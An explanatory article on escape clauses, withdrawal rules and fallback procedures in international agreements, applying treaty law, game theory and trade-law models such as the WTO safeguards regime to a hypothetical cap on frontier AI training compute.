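# Escape clauses and fallback procedures in international agreements on AI

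## What are escape clauses and fallback procedures?

An escape clause is a provision in an international agreement that lets a party temporarily depart from an obligation, under stated conditions, without leaving the agreement. A fallback procedure is a set of steps that the parties agree in advance to take if a violation is suspected or proven, or if the agreement collapses. Trade treaties have contained escape clauses since the 1940s. Arms control treaties rely more on withdrawal clauses, which let a party leave altogether. These provisions are now relevant to artificial intelligence because some researchers and officials want states to limit the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. A government considering such a limit will want to know how it could get out of it and what would happen if another party cheated.

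### One treaty, several ways out

Suppose two states, A and B, sign a treaty that caps the compute either may use to train an AI model. (Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, or the amount of calculation they perform.) Two years later, A learns that a third country, C, which never signed, is about to train a model above the cap. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses a very similar scenario as the representative case for leaving a treaty, in which a non-signatory that used to lag well behind acquires the chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. Nobody has broken the treaty, and what A may do now depends on its terms.

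With an escape clause, A could declare that C's project meets the stated condition, exceed the cap for perhaps a year, and then come back under it. A would remain a party and keep its reporting duties, and B would still have to comply unless the agreement gave it matching relief. The best-known escape clause in trade law allows safeguard measures, which are temporary import restrictions that a government may impose when imports seriously injure a domestic industry.

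A and B could also agree to put the cap on hold for both of them. Lawyers call this suspension, though the term is ambiguous. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* lists formal suspension among the things that parties do collectively, but also describes an escape as one party's temporary suspension of its own obligations. The important difference for A is that a joint suspension also frees B from the cap.

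Withdrawal is more drastic. A would announce that it was leaving and be free of its obligations once a notice period had passed. Since this treaty has only two parties, A's departure would end it for B as well. A treaty with many parties generally continues among those who stay. Helfer reports that Koremenos and Nau found an exit clause in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties, although more than half of the security agreements had none. The notice period is usually twelve or six months, and most clauses don't require a party to give reasons. Arms control is the notable exception. Under a supreme-interests clause, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give its reasons, but it generally remains the judge of whether the events qualify. A could presumably cite C's data centre as such an event.

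If the treaty runs for a fixed term, A might wait for it to expire and vote against renewal. Finke considers it an advantage of this design that nobody can dispute whether the expiry date has arrived. The weaknesses are that AI developers who expect the parties not to renew can spend the final months preparing to scale up, and that everyone with a stake in the outcome knows exactly when to lobby.

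Once someone meets a relaxation condition, the limits loosen or end for all parties. Finke pictures a series of gradual increases in the compute cap, each tied to a condition, and reserves the name "termination condition" for one that ends the agreement for good. The natural trigger is good news, such as a consensus among experts that the risk has fallen, so a relaxation condition would probably not help A respond to C's project. There is also little precedent for it. Finke surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that set out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

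In a second case, C is nowhere near the cap, but A's analysts believe that B has secretly trained a model above it. That would be defection, which means breaking the agreement for advantage, openly or in secret, when the party could have complied or used a permitted way out. A now needs a fallback procedure that settles who examines the evidence, how soon B must answer, whether A may exceed the cap in the meantime, and what happens to the chips if the treaty ends. A rushed decision risks a false alarm, a finding of violation against a party that complied, which could wreck a working treaty. A slow one may outlast the response window, the time in which a finding of defection still leaves the other parties able to restore their position. Because C promised nothing, its behaviour could never trigger this procedure unless the negotiators had extended it to outsiders.

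### Formal and informal flexibility

Negotiators can write all of these into an agreement, and Helfer's classification is useful partly because it also covers unwritten practices. Helfer separates formal mechanisms from informal practices, then sorts both by the stage of the treaty's life (entry into force, operation or cessation) and by whether one state can act alone or the parties must act together. Formally, a single state can attach a reservation when it joins, invoke an escape clause while the treaty operates, or withdraw. The parties together can phase in obligations, amend the treaty, limit its duration, suspend it or terminate it.

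Informal ways of avoiding or changing treaty obligations are less respectable than formal ones. A state acting alone can interpret an ambiguous term in its own favour, withhold funds from the treaty's activities, stop taking part or not comply. Together, the parties can reach unwritten side agreements, modify their obligations through conduct, or let the treaty fall into disuse while it remains formally in force. Some scholars whom Helfer cites even treat noncompliance as a safety valve.

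Informal flexibility would be tempting for A. Without any announcement or notice period, it could decide that "training" covers only the first, largest phase of building a model, and that the heavy computation it performs afterwards does not count. B could hardly tell from outside whether A had adopted a strained reading of the treaty or had started to cheat. A formal escape at least happens in the open, which seems a strong reason to provide one in a treaty about a technology whose technical terms shift every year or two.

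### What applies when the text is silent

Negotiators sometimes leave escape clauses out of a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties then supplies default rules for written agreements between states. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American governments have accepted much of it as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

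Article 54 allows a party to leave either under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties, which they can give at any time after consulting the other contracting states. Under Article 56, if a treaty has no provision on termination or withdrawal, a party is presumed to have no right to leave unless it shows that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. It must then give twelve months' notice. Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a state that tries to withdraw without meeting the conditions remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing its obligations.

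The drafting history of Article 56 supports arguments both for and against the view that the nature of a compute cap implies a right to leave. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, reporting to the International Law Commission (the UN body that prepared the Convention), proposed one list of treaties that a state could leave, which included commercial treaties, and another of treaties that would continue indefinitely, which included disarmament treaties. The Commission was divided over the lists, and Article 56 was a compromise that mentions a treaty's "nature" without defining it. A cap on training runs restrains a commercial industry for security reasons. It looks closer to disarmament, so A would have a weak case for an implied right to leave. According to Helfer, it is an open question whether Article 56 binds a state outside the Convention, although at least one scholar insists that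 it has become customary law.

North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could withdraw, citing the missing clause and the nature of the rights the covenant protects. The Secretary-General, relying on Article 54, also concluded that North Korea could not leave unless every other party consented.

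Article 60 covers "material" breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal ground or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured state may then terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. In a treaty with more parties, the others can suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, any party except the violator can suspend its own performance. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind for this last rule. A compute cap would plausibly fall under it too, so one large violation by one party could let all the others suspend their performance.

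Article 60 lacks most of what a fallback procedure would contain, including inspectors, a standard of evidence and a graduated response. Under Article 65, a state that invokes a breach must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. That may be a long time to wait if the violator is in the middle of a training run.

The remaining option is Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, which seems to fit A's original problem but would be hard for A to use. Finke suggests that one likely case for it would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the parties have. But a party can rely on a change only if the parties did not foresee it, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be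 performed. People who write about AI treaties already foresee a non-signatory catching up, so negotiators who read that literature could hardly claim surprise. A's obligation to stay under the cap is also the same after C's advance as before it. Only the burden of complying has grown, and A would have to persuade the others that this amounts to a transformed obligation. If A and B want C's progress to count as a reason to depart, they would do much better to say so in the agreement.

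### Why anyone would keep the cap

A legal right to leave an agreement matters little if each party would rather cheat from the first day. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does. But if both break it, both end up worse off than if both had kept it. The table gives invented payoffs for players A and B, where higher is better.

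| | B keeps the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A exceeds the cap** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B keeps to the cap, A gets 5 by exceeding it and 3 by keeping to it. If B exceeds the cap, A gets 1 by exceeding it too and 0 by keeping to it. So A exceeds the cap whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had kept to the cap.

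Bharath Reddy's *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (2026), in The Indian Express, describes AI development as a collective action problem of this kind on two levels. Reddy argues that a company that delays a release or spends heavily on safety may give its competitors an advantage, and that governments face the same problem with each other.

When A and B play repeatedly, the prospect of losing the other side's cooperation can be enough to make them comply, without a court or police force. Suppose each keeps the cap until the other breaks it, after which both exceed it for good. Cheating then earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, while complying earns 3 in every round. If there is always a one-in-two chance of another round, the expected number of rounds is two, and both strategies earn an expected total of 6 (3 + 3 for complying, 5 +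 1 for cheating). If another round is more likely than that, complying earns more.

The argument depends on B noticing the cheating, though. If B takes one extra round to do so, A collects 5 twice, and with these payoffs the chance of another round must exceed about 71 per cent for A to do better by complying. The argument also depends on the later rounds mattering. A breakout is a defection meant to gain a decisive lead before the others can respond, and a state that expects its breakout to succeed has no reason to fear retaliation in the next round. Whether advanced AI could give anyone such a lead is uncertain, and much of the case for or against a particular AI treaty depends on the answer.

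The payoffs are also open to dispute. A government that seriously feared losing control of an AI system might prefer joint restraint even to winning the race alone. If the two 5s in the table were 2s, the dilemma would disappear, and each side would keep the cap if it were confident that the other would. The problem would then be assurance, which is still hard, but inspections and early warning could help much more with it.

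### Where AI agreements stand

Governments have one binding treaty text devoted to AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, adopted in May 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap compute. TRT World, in *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, described it as the first legally binding international treaty on the use of AI, open to countries outside Europe. According to SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, the European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, after which the Council of the EU still had to give final approval.

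China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next round for the 27th, apparently of November, but this does not establish that the delegations met.

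Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains that understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

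In Helfer's terms, this is the most informal kind of flexibility. An unwritten understanding has no notice period and falls outside the Vienna Convention, so either government could drop it at any time or deny having broken it. The incident channel is more promising because it gives each side someone to call, which could be the first step of a fallback procedure. But so far there is no limit on AI development whose violation would prompt the call. The Indian Express piece, written around the September summit, called incident communication the most feasible form of cooperation and limits on capability unlikely. Trump's talk of guardrails is a shift from his position then, but it has no specifics yet.

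As of late November 2026, no government is publicly known to have accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI development. Companies have made pledges, some in a voluntary White House accord, and researchers have drafted treaties. States have used, abused and fought over escape and withdrawal clauses for decades, but that experience comes from trade and arms control rather than AI.

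## Why can a way out make an agreement last longer?

If A and B respond to any breach of the compute cap by exceeding it permanently, each has a strong reason to comply, but the agreement may not survive even a short period when complying is unusually hard. Suppose A's government would normally keep to the cap, but an election is approaching and the country's largest AI company threatens to move abroad. For a few months, the government expects to lose more by complying than it would from B's retaliation, so it exceeds the cap. B retaliates, and the agreement ends, although both governments still wanted it. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this "involuntary defection".

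In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue that a trade agreement lasts longer, and is easier for governments to sign, if it has an escape clause. The clause lets a government under unusual pressure break the rules for a short time if it accepts a penalty that the parties agreed in advance.

### Paying to break the rules

In the model, two countries trade one good, and each country has a single firm that makes it. Every period, each government sets a trade barrier. Its payoff is the sum of consumers' benefit, tariff revenue and the domestic firm's profits, with the profits multiplied by a weight that represents the firm's political influence. This weight changes unpredictably from period to period. For example, the firm may lobby harder because imports have suddenly become cheaper, or a campaign finance reform may reduce its influence.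 Each government knows its own current weight but not the other's.

These payoffs produce a prisoner's dilemma. The more influence the firm has, the more its government gains from raising the barrier while the other country keeps its own low. If there is no escape clause, the governments rely on permanent retaliation, as A and B do. This is enough to deter defection in every period only if

largest possible gain from defecting < [δ / (1 − δ)] × (P − N)

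Here P is the average payoff per period when both cooperate, N is the average when neither does, and δ (the discount factor) is the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the current one. The right-hand side is the value of the future cooperation that a defector loses. Since the left-hand side is the largest gain any shock could produce, even a very rare shock can make the condition fail.

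Rosendorff and Milner then give each government a third option, an escape clause that lets it break the rules openly if it accepts a penalty, k. A government complies as long as its gain from breaking the rules is below k. If the gain is higher, it raises its barrier, accepts the penalty, and goes back to cooperating in the next period. The other government doesn't retaliate, because it may need the clause itself one day. This works as long as k does not exceed K, the penalty at which a government would be indifferent between using the clause and leaving for good. If k is above K, a government that suffers a large shock defects instead of using the clause.

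The countries negotiate k before the first period, when neither knows who will need the clause. Rosendorff and Milner assume that the two countries are identical, so both want the k that makes the agreement most valuable, or K if that value would be higher than K. Unequal countries would find it harder to agree, because a government that interest groups can easily capture would want a lower k than one that can resist them.

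Agreements differ in what they require of a state that uses an escape clause. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on which the world trade system rests, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate the affected exporters or face equivalent retaliation. No outside authority has to enforce such a requirement, since the other states treat failure to meet it as defection. An international body only has to check that the state has met the requirement and tell the others. Contract lawyers have a similar idea, efficient breach, which holds that the law should sometimes let a party break a contract and pay damages.

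Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) describes how the expectation that an agreement will last makes it enforceable but can also delay it, because governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for a long time. Rosendorff and Milner reply that an escape clause makes signing easier by lowering the stakes of the initial bargain, since a government that gets a poor deal can depart from it when the deal hurts most. Governments that don't know which of them future shocks will hit also have less reason to fight over the terms.

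They show formally that cooperation can survive however little governments value the future, provided that k is low enough, but they count paying k to escape as cooperation. Very impatient governments would need a very low k and would use the clause constantly, so their agreement would last but would hardly restrain them.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and much simpler than the model. A state gains 2 by breaking the compute cap in a normal period and 8 under high pressure. Either way, it loses future cooperation worth 5. (The payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table give the same 2 and 5 if a government weights each period five-sevenths as much as the one before.) In every period, A and B each have a 0.1 probability of facing high pressure, independently of each other.

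Without an escape clause, a state complies in a normal period, because 2 is less than 5, and defects under high pressure, because 8 is more than 5. The chance that neither state faces high pressure is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agreement breaks with probability 0.19 in each period. It lasts 1/0.19, or about 5.3 periods, on average, even though each state wants to keep it nine-tenths of the time.

The table adds an escape clause and shows what a state does at three different costs, given its net gain from each option. Compliance always counts as 0.

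| Escape cost | Normal period | High pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escape: 2 − 1 = 1. Defect: 2 − 5 = −3. The state escapes. | Escape: 8 − 1 = 7. Defect: 8 − 5 = 3. The state escapes. | The treaty stays in force, but neither state ever keeps the cap. |
| 3 | Escape: 2 − 3 = −1. Defect: −3. The state complies. | Escape: 8 − 3 = 5. Defect: 3. The state escapes. | Each state exceeds the cap in one period out of ten and then returns. |
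| 6 | Escape: 2 − 6 = −4. Defect: −3. The state complies. | Escape: 8 − 6 = 2. Defect: 3. The state defects. | The agreement breaks as if it had no escape clause. |

Any cost between 2 and 5 deters routine use of the escape clause while still making paying better than defecting when the pressure is high. The shock that used to end the agreement about every 5.3 periods now causes a temporary departure instead.

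B still suffers while A escapes. In Rosendorff and Milner's payoffs, the escaping government loses k, but its partner receives none of it and gets the worst outcome in the game for that period. So if the cost in the example goes to no one, the parties should set it just above 2. If A pays it to B as compensation, a higher cost wastes nothing and makes A's escape easier for B to accept.

The example also assumes that the value of future cooperation is 5, whatever terms the parties agree on. In the full model this value depends on k, because a state expects less future cooperation if it thinks its partner will escape often.

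More parties make an escape clause both more necessary and more disruptive. With ten states, the chance that at least one faces high pressure in a given period is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Without an escape clause, their agreement would last about a period and a half on average. With one, it could survive, but at least one state would exceed the cap in about two periods out of three. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, ask how well the two-country logic would hold in a large group, where many simultaneous escapes would make behaviour harder to interpret and threats of punishment might lose credibility. Rosendorff and Milner don't answer this question.

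### When only A knows how much pressure it faces

In the example, B doesn't need to know whether A's government is really under pressure. If using the escape clause means losing 3, a government that would gain only 2 from it won't use it. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, concentrate on the problem of pressure that the other side can't verify. The governments in their model also face such pressure at random and have no outside enforcer. But they negotiate ceilings on tariffs, and a government may set any tariff up to its ceiling.

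Suppose the parties add an escape clause that allows a higher tariff ceiling in exceptional times, and each government can declare when those times are. Bagwell and Staiger prove that such a clause is worthless if governments give up nothing by using it. Every government that wants a tariff above the normal ceiling will claim to be under great pressure, so the normal ceiling will no longer limit tariffs.

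A government in this model can cheat by pretending to be under pressure, which looks exactly like lawful use of the clause, or by exceeding even the higher ceiling, which everyone sees. Fear that the agreement will collapse deters open cheating if governments are patient enough. The other side never learns of a pretence, so that fear can't deter it, but a cost on using the clause can.

Bagwell and Staiger consider several ways to deter governments from using an escape clause needlessly. The agreement could require a government that uses the clause to set exactly the higher tariff, which would be higher than a government under little pressure would want. It could require a payment to the trading partner that rises with the tariff. With such payments, sufficiently patient governments can reach the tariffs that are best for both countries together, whatever the pressure turns out to be. Or the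 agreement could bar a government that has just used the clause from using it again in the next period, which gives a government under mild pressure a reason to save it for later. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules contain a restriction of this type.

A waiting rule could easily fail in the worked example. If A escapes this year and pressure is high again next year, A can't use the clause and again compares a gain of 8 with a loss of 5, so it defects. Bagwell and Staiger show that a waiting rule improves on a single ceiling if governments are patient, the higher ceiling is only slightly above the normal one, and every level of pressure within the range is equally likely. An AI treaty whose parties expect large shocks would not meet those conditions.

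They also find that governments slightly too impatient to keep the best ceiling may have to accept a higher one. Very impatient governments may not be able to sustain any commitment. If one party to a compute cap cares mainly about the next two years, the cap may have to be looser from the start, because that party would be too tempted to break a strict one.

### Proof instead of a price

Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, drop the assumption that nobody can check a claim of pressure. In their model, a government can set any tariff below its ceiling without explanation. To exceed the ceiling, it must undergo a costly investigation that reveals its true situation. It may then set the tariff that is best for both countries together. The investigation replaces willingness to pay a penalty as the evidence of need.

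The optimal agreement allows a government to exceed its tariff ceiling only when the joint gain from a higher tariff exceeds the cost of the investigation. A government deciding alone would do so more often because it would ignore the harm to foreign exporters. Beshkar and Bond also prove that cheaper verification never requires a higher ceiling and usually allows a lower one. If governments can obtain relief in a real emergency, they need less room under the ceiling in ordinary times.

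Many trade agreements leave a lot of slack. Across 106 WTO members in 2007, the negotiated ceiling was above the actual tariff for 54 per cent of product lines, though these covered only 22 per cent of imports. Beshkar and Bond argue that slack suits countries whose tariffs do little damage abroad, while a country with enough market power to hurt its partners should have a tight ceiling and rely on an escape clause with verification. Their formal result holds only for an importer smaller than its trading partner.

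For compute, this suggests a strict cap and a demanding escape procedure for the leading AI powers, and a looser cap for states whose training runs would barely affect anyone else. Cheap and credible verification would make the strict cap easier to accept. But proving the facts that would justify an escape may require revealing secrets. If A wants to exceed the cap because C, the outsider, is buying chips, A's best evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages that it doesn't want to show B.

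The models so far treat political pressure as an outside shock to a government. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, by Buzard, lets lobbies create that pressure. Once lobbies can use the escape clause to obtain protection, they have a reason to lobby harder, and the clause can no longer provide relief from genuine shocks. Buzard suggests that this may explain why WTO rules tie safeguards to measurable economic indicators.

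If an AI treaty let a government escape its obligations whenever domestic pressure became severe, AI companies there would have the same incentive to create that pressure. A trigger they can't bring about by lobbying, such as a documented training run by a non-signatory, seems much safer.

### Agreements that expire

Escape clauses suit temporary problems, but parties that don't know how an agreement will distribute its benefits may need to change its terms for everyone. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states in this position, which sign for a limited time, learn from experience who gains how much, and then renegotiate. This design becomes more attractive as the division of gains becomes more uncertain.

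The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas, had this problem. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant shares, while many African states expected their production to grow and wanted room for it. A limited term let them agree on quotas without making them permanent. Koremenos's own example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its parties agreed to for 25 years and then extended indefinitely in 1995.

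In Koremenos's model, a limited term is less valuable when there is more noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. Noise makes experience harder to interpret. If AI progress slowed after a cap took effect, the parties might not know whether the cap, a chip shortage or the exhaustion of a research method was responsible. They would then renegotiate knowing little more than they did at the start.

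Learning seems to drive the renegotiation of investment treaties. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue that states reopen these treaties after they learn what their commitments mean legally and politically. A fixed term may not be the only way to allow such renegotiation. *Contracting on Time* (2005), a theoretical paper on contracts between two trading partners, concludes that either repeatedly renegotiated fixed terms or a permanent contract with notice of termination can give the partners the right incentive to invest in the relationship.

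The typical international agreement has a finite duration, according to the random sample of economic, environmental, human rights and security agreements in Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016). Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones are finite. Koremenos also reports in the opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, that the average agreement has no escape clause. These findings conflict with the view of Rosendorff and Milner, who believe that states use expiry dates and planned renegotiation less than escape clauses because they are more burdensome. Escape clauses may still be the better tool in trade, but most negotiators seem to prefer an expiry date.

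A state that expects to grow stronger has a particular reason to want a way out. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that such a state makes a concession by accepting provisions that make exit harder. An AI power that expects to overtake its rival would want a compute cap with a short term and easy exit, while the current leader would want its advantage protected for longer. The two might struggle to agree even on the expiry date. A deadline also raises Finke's worry again that developers will spend the last months preparing to scale up.

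### From tariffs to training runs

The models of costly escape assume that other states can see a departure, that the pressure that caused it is temporary, and that its effects largely end when the government returns to the rules. These assumptions fit a temporary tariff reasonably well, but may all fail for a temporary breach of a compute cap.

Bagwell and Staiger can assume that everyone sees a tariff, because customs officers apply it openly and importers pay it. A training run is harder to see because it takes place inside a data centre. If a state loses 3 by using the escape clause and 5 by being caught cheating, it does better to cheat in secret whenever the chance of detection is below 60 per cent.

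Some of the pressure on an AI agreement would be temporary. A government might face a close election, or want a stronger model to repair software during a wave of cyberattacks. But the pressure from C's arrival at the frontier would last more than a year. If A's gain from exceeding the cap stays at 8, A will pay 3 and use the escape clause every period, leaving B as the only state that keeps the cap. The parties would then have to raise the cap or renegotiate, since repeated use of a temporary clause would amount to a permanent exemption for A.

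C's advance would also put pressure on A and B at the same time. Rosendorff and Milner say their central result would still hold if shocks hit both countries together. But in their payoffs, if both governments escape at once, each incurs the penalty k and gets no more than it would from mutual defection. A and B would do better to suspend the cap jointly and avoid the penalty.

A steady rise in the value of AI would eventually make a fixed escape cost too low, even without shocks. In the trade models, the pressure is drawn from the same range in every period, but the gain from an extra training run could grow each year. Suppose the gain in a normal period starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 per period, while the escape cost stays at 3. From the fourth period, escaping is profitable even in a normal period. Without the escape clause, a state would start defecting in normal periods from the eighth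 period, when the gain reaches 5.5. Negotiators would have to raise the escape cost as the gain grows, which is a good reason to combine an escape clause with regular renegotiation.

The most serious problem with an escape clause in a training cap is that the effects of using it are hard to reverse. When a government removes a temporary tariff, the protection ends and imports can recover, though exporters have lost some sales and a few firms may have closed. But a state that ends a training run still has the model, which it can use for years, perhaps to develop a better one. Even if the state deletes the files, its engineers keep what they learned.

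In the worked example, suppose one breach gives a state a permanent lead worth an extra 2 in every later period, whatever the other state does. With the same weight on the future as before, the lead is worth 5 in total. Breaking the cap in a normal period now gains 7, so an escape cost has to exceed 7 to deter routine use. But no state will accept a cost above 5, because that is all it would lose by defecting. No escape cost can meet both conditions, so the agreement fails in the first period. Even under normal conditions, each state defects because the gain of 7 exceeds the loss of 5. If both defect together, it is possible that neither will get the lead.

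A shorter lead would do less damage. If it lasts one period after the breach, it adds about 1.4 to the gain, and any escape cost between 3.4 and 5 still works. If it lasts two periods, the cost has to lie between about 4.5 and 5, a range so narrow that real negotiators would probably miss it. If it lasts three periods, no escape cost works. Whether an escape clause could work in an AI treaty therefore depends heavily on how quickly other states can catch up.

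The result also depends on what happens to A's lead after open defection. Suppose B could catch up immediately if it were free of the cap, but not while it complied. A would then accept an escape cost of up to 10, because a lawful escape would preserve both future cooperation and its lead. A cost between 7 and 10 would work on A's side, but it's hard to see why B would agree to it. B tolerates an escape because it may want the same treatment later, and a lasting lead for A could make that promise worthless. The negotiators would have to give B a right to match A's training run immediately. This would remove the lead and restore the old range of 2 to 5, but one state's emergency would then loosen the cap for everyone.

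Irreversible gains may also help explain why arms control treaties rarely contain escape clauses. A state that escaped from a missile ban for a year would still have the missiles, or at least the knowledge of how to build them. Rosendorff and Milner point out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty have no provision for a temporary departure. They suggest, but don't test, another explanation, which is that domestic pressure is less of a problem in arms control, where the public and interest groups are less organised and the military may take part in the negotiations.

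The two explanations predict different things about AI. If domestic pressure matters more, governments should want escape clauses in an AI treaty as much as they do in trade agreements, because AI companies are rich, organised and able to lobby. If irreversibility matters more, a treaty limiting AI should look more like an arms control treaty, with a withdrawal clause and few temporary exceptions. The second prediction seems more plausible for limits on training.

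The harm from an escape may also be irreversible. If the parties adopted the cap because they feared losing control of a more capable system, one authorised training run could cause the accident the treaty was meant to prevent. In Beshkar and Bond's terms, an escape is justified only if it makes the parties jointly better off. If the danger falls on everyone, a payment from A to B would not change whether the escape meets that test.

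An escape clause could still be useful for obligations whose suspension has few lasting effects. A might postpone an inspection for a month during a military crisis, or run an already permitted model on more chips than usual to deal with a cyberattack. B could check afterwards that the inspection took place or that A had returned the chips to their normal use. Letting A train a more capable model would be much harder to reverse.

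## How do trade agreements keep escape clauses from being abused?

Governments have used escape clauses most in trade, so trade provides the best record of how they behave when they can claim an emergency. Tariffs are easier to undo than training runs, but the argument over who decides whether an emergency is real would be much the same under a compute cap.

### How the escape clause developed

The United States and Mexico put an escape clause in their 1942 trade agreement. According to Beshkar and Bond, it applied when unforeseen developments and trade concessions increased imports and damaged a domestic industry. Congress pressed President Truman in 1945 to include such a clause in all future agreements, and very similar wording became Article XIX of GATT.

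Under Article XIX, a government could raise a tariff it had promised to keep low, for as long as it needed to prevent or repair serious injury to an industry. Normally it had to consult the exporting countries first. In an emergency it could raise the tariff at once and negotiate compensation later, as *GATT experience with safeguards* (1998) explains. If the talks failed, an exporting country could withdraw "substantially equivalent" concessions. It had to do so within ninety days of the start of the measure, according to the WTO's index to the article, and give thirty days' written notice.

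In an early dispute, Czechoslovakia objected when the United States withdrew a tariff concession on women's fur felt hats in 1950. A working party of GATT members accepted that American negotiators could not have foreseen how far a change in fashion would help imported hats. It also gave the United States the benefit of any reasonable doubt about whether the injury to its hat makers was serious. With reviewers this lenient, a government that had held a proper inquiry had little reason to fear a ruling against it.

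Bown and Crowley (2005) count 150 uses of Article XIX in the GATT years, few for such a large trading system. One reason is that governments had easier ways to protect an industry. Without owing compensation, they could impose antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that a foreign company exports at an unfairly low price. *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* (Bown 2002) reports that governments took 18 measures under Article XIX and more than 700 antidumping measures from 1987 to 1994. Governments also pressed exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily", as Japan did with cars sold to the United States from 1981.

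The 1994 Agreement on Safeguards, one of the treaties that came with the new WTO, was meant to bring governments back to using the escape clause. It banned voluntary export restraints and imposed time limits on safeguard measures, but also reduced the compensation a government owed for using them.

### The American steel tariffs of 2002

Under the 1994 rules, a government that wants to impose a safeguard measure must first have a domestic authority investigate in public, hear importers and exporters, and publish its reasons. In June 2001 the Bush administration asked the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, to investigate steel imports. The investigation led to tariffs that other countries disputed.

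The authority must find that increased imports have caused or threaten "serious injury", which the agreement defines as a significant overall impairment in the industry's position. It looks at factors such as sales, output, profits and jobs. Foreign companies need not have done anything unfair. Bown and Crowley give the example of several American shoe firms close to bankruptcy because customers prefer the shoes of a new, highly efficient Argentine company. In October 2001 the Commission found injury or a threat of it in 12 of 33 groups of steel products, and split evenly on four more.

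A safeguard measure may last up to four years, or eight if the government shows that the industry still needs it and is adjusting. If it lasts more than a year, the government must relax it at regular intervals. For example, when President Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent in March 2002 for about three years, the top rate was to fall to 24 and then 18 per cent. After a measure ends, the government generally has to wait as long as the measure lasted, and at least two years, before protecting the same product again, which is the waiting rule that Bagwell and Staiger modelled.

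The government must also consult the exporting countries and try to agree on compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods. The European Union asked the United States for compensation for its steel tariffs. The United States excluded hundreds of steel products from the tariffs, but the two sides did not agree on compensation.

If the countries cannot agree on compensation within thirty days, exporting countries may retaliate by suspending equivalent concessions. But they must wait three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the measure complies with the agreement. A government that responds lawfully to a real surge can therefore protect its industry for three years without compensating exporters or facing retaliation. The EU argued that imports of some of the steel products had not risen in absolute terms. It drew up a short list of American goods against which it claimed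 it could retaliate immediately, and a much longer list in case it won a legal challenge.

Eight WTO members, including the EU, brought that challenge. In November 2003 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, ruled that all the tariffs were unlawful. The Commission had not properly explained how unforeseen developments had led to the increases in imports. It had also included Canadian and Mexican steel when assessing injury, although Bush then exempted both countries. The EU was ready to impose duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December, saying economic circumstances had changed.

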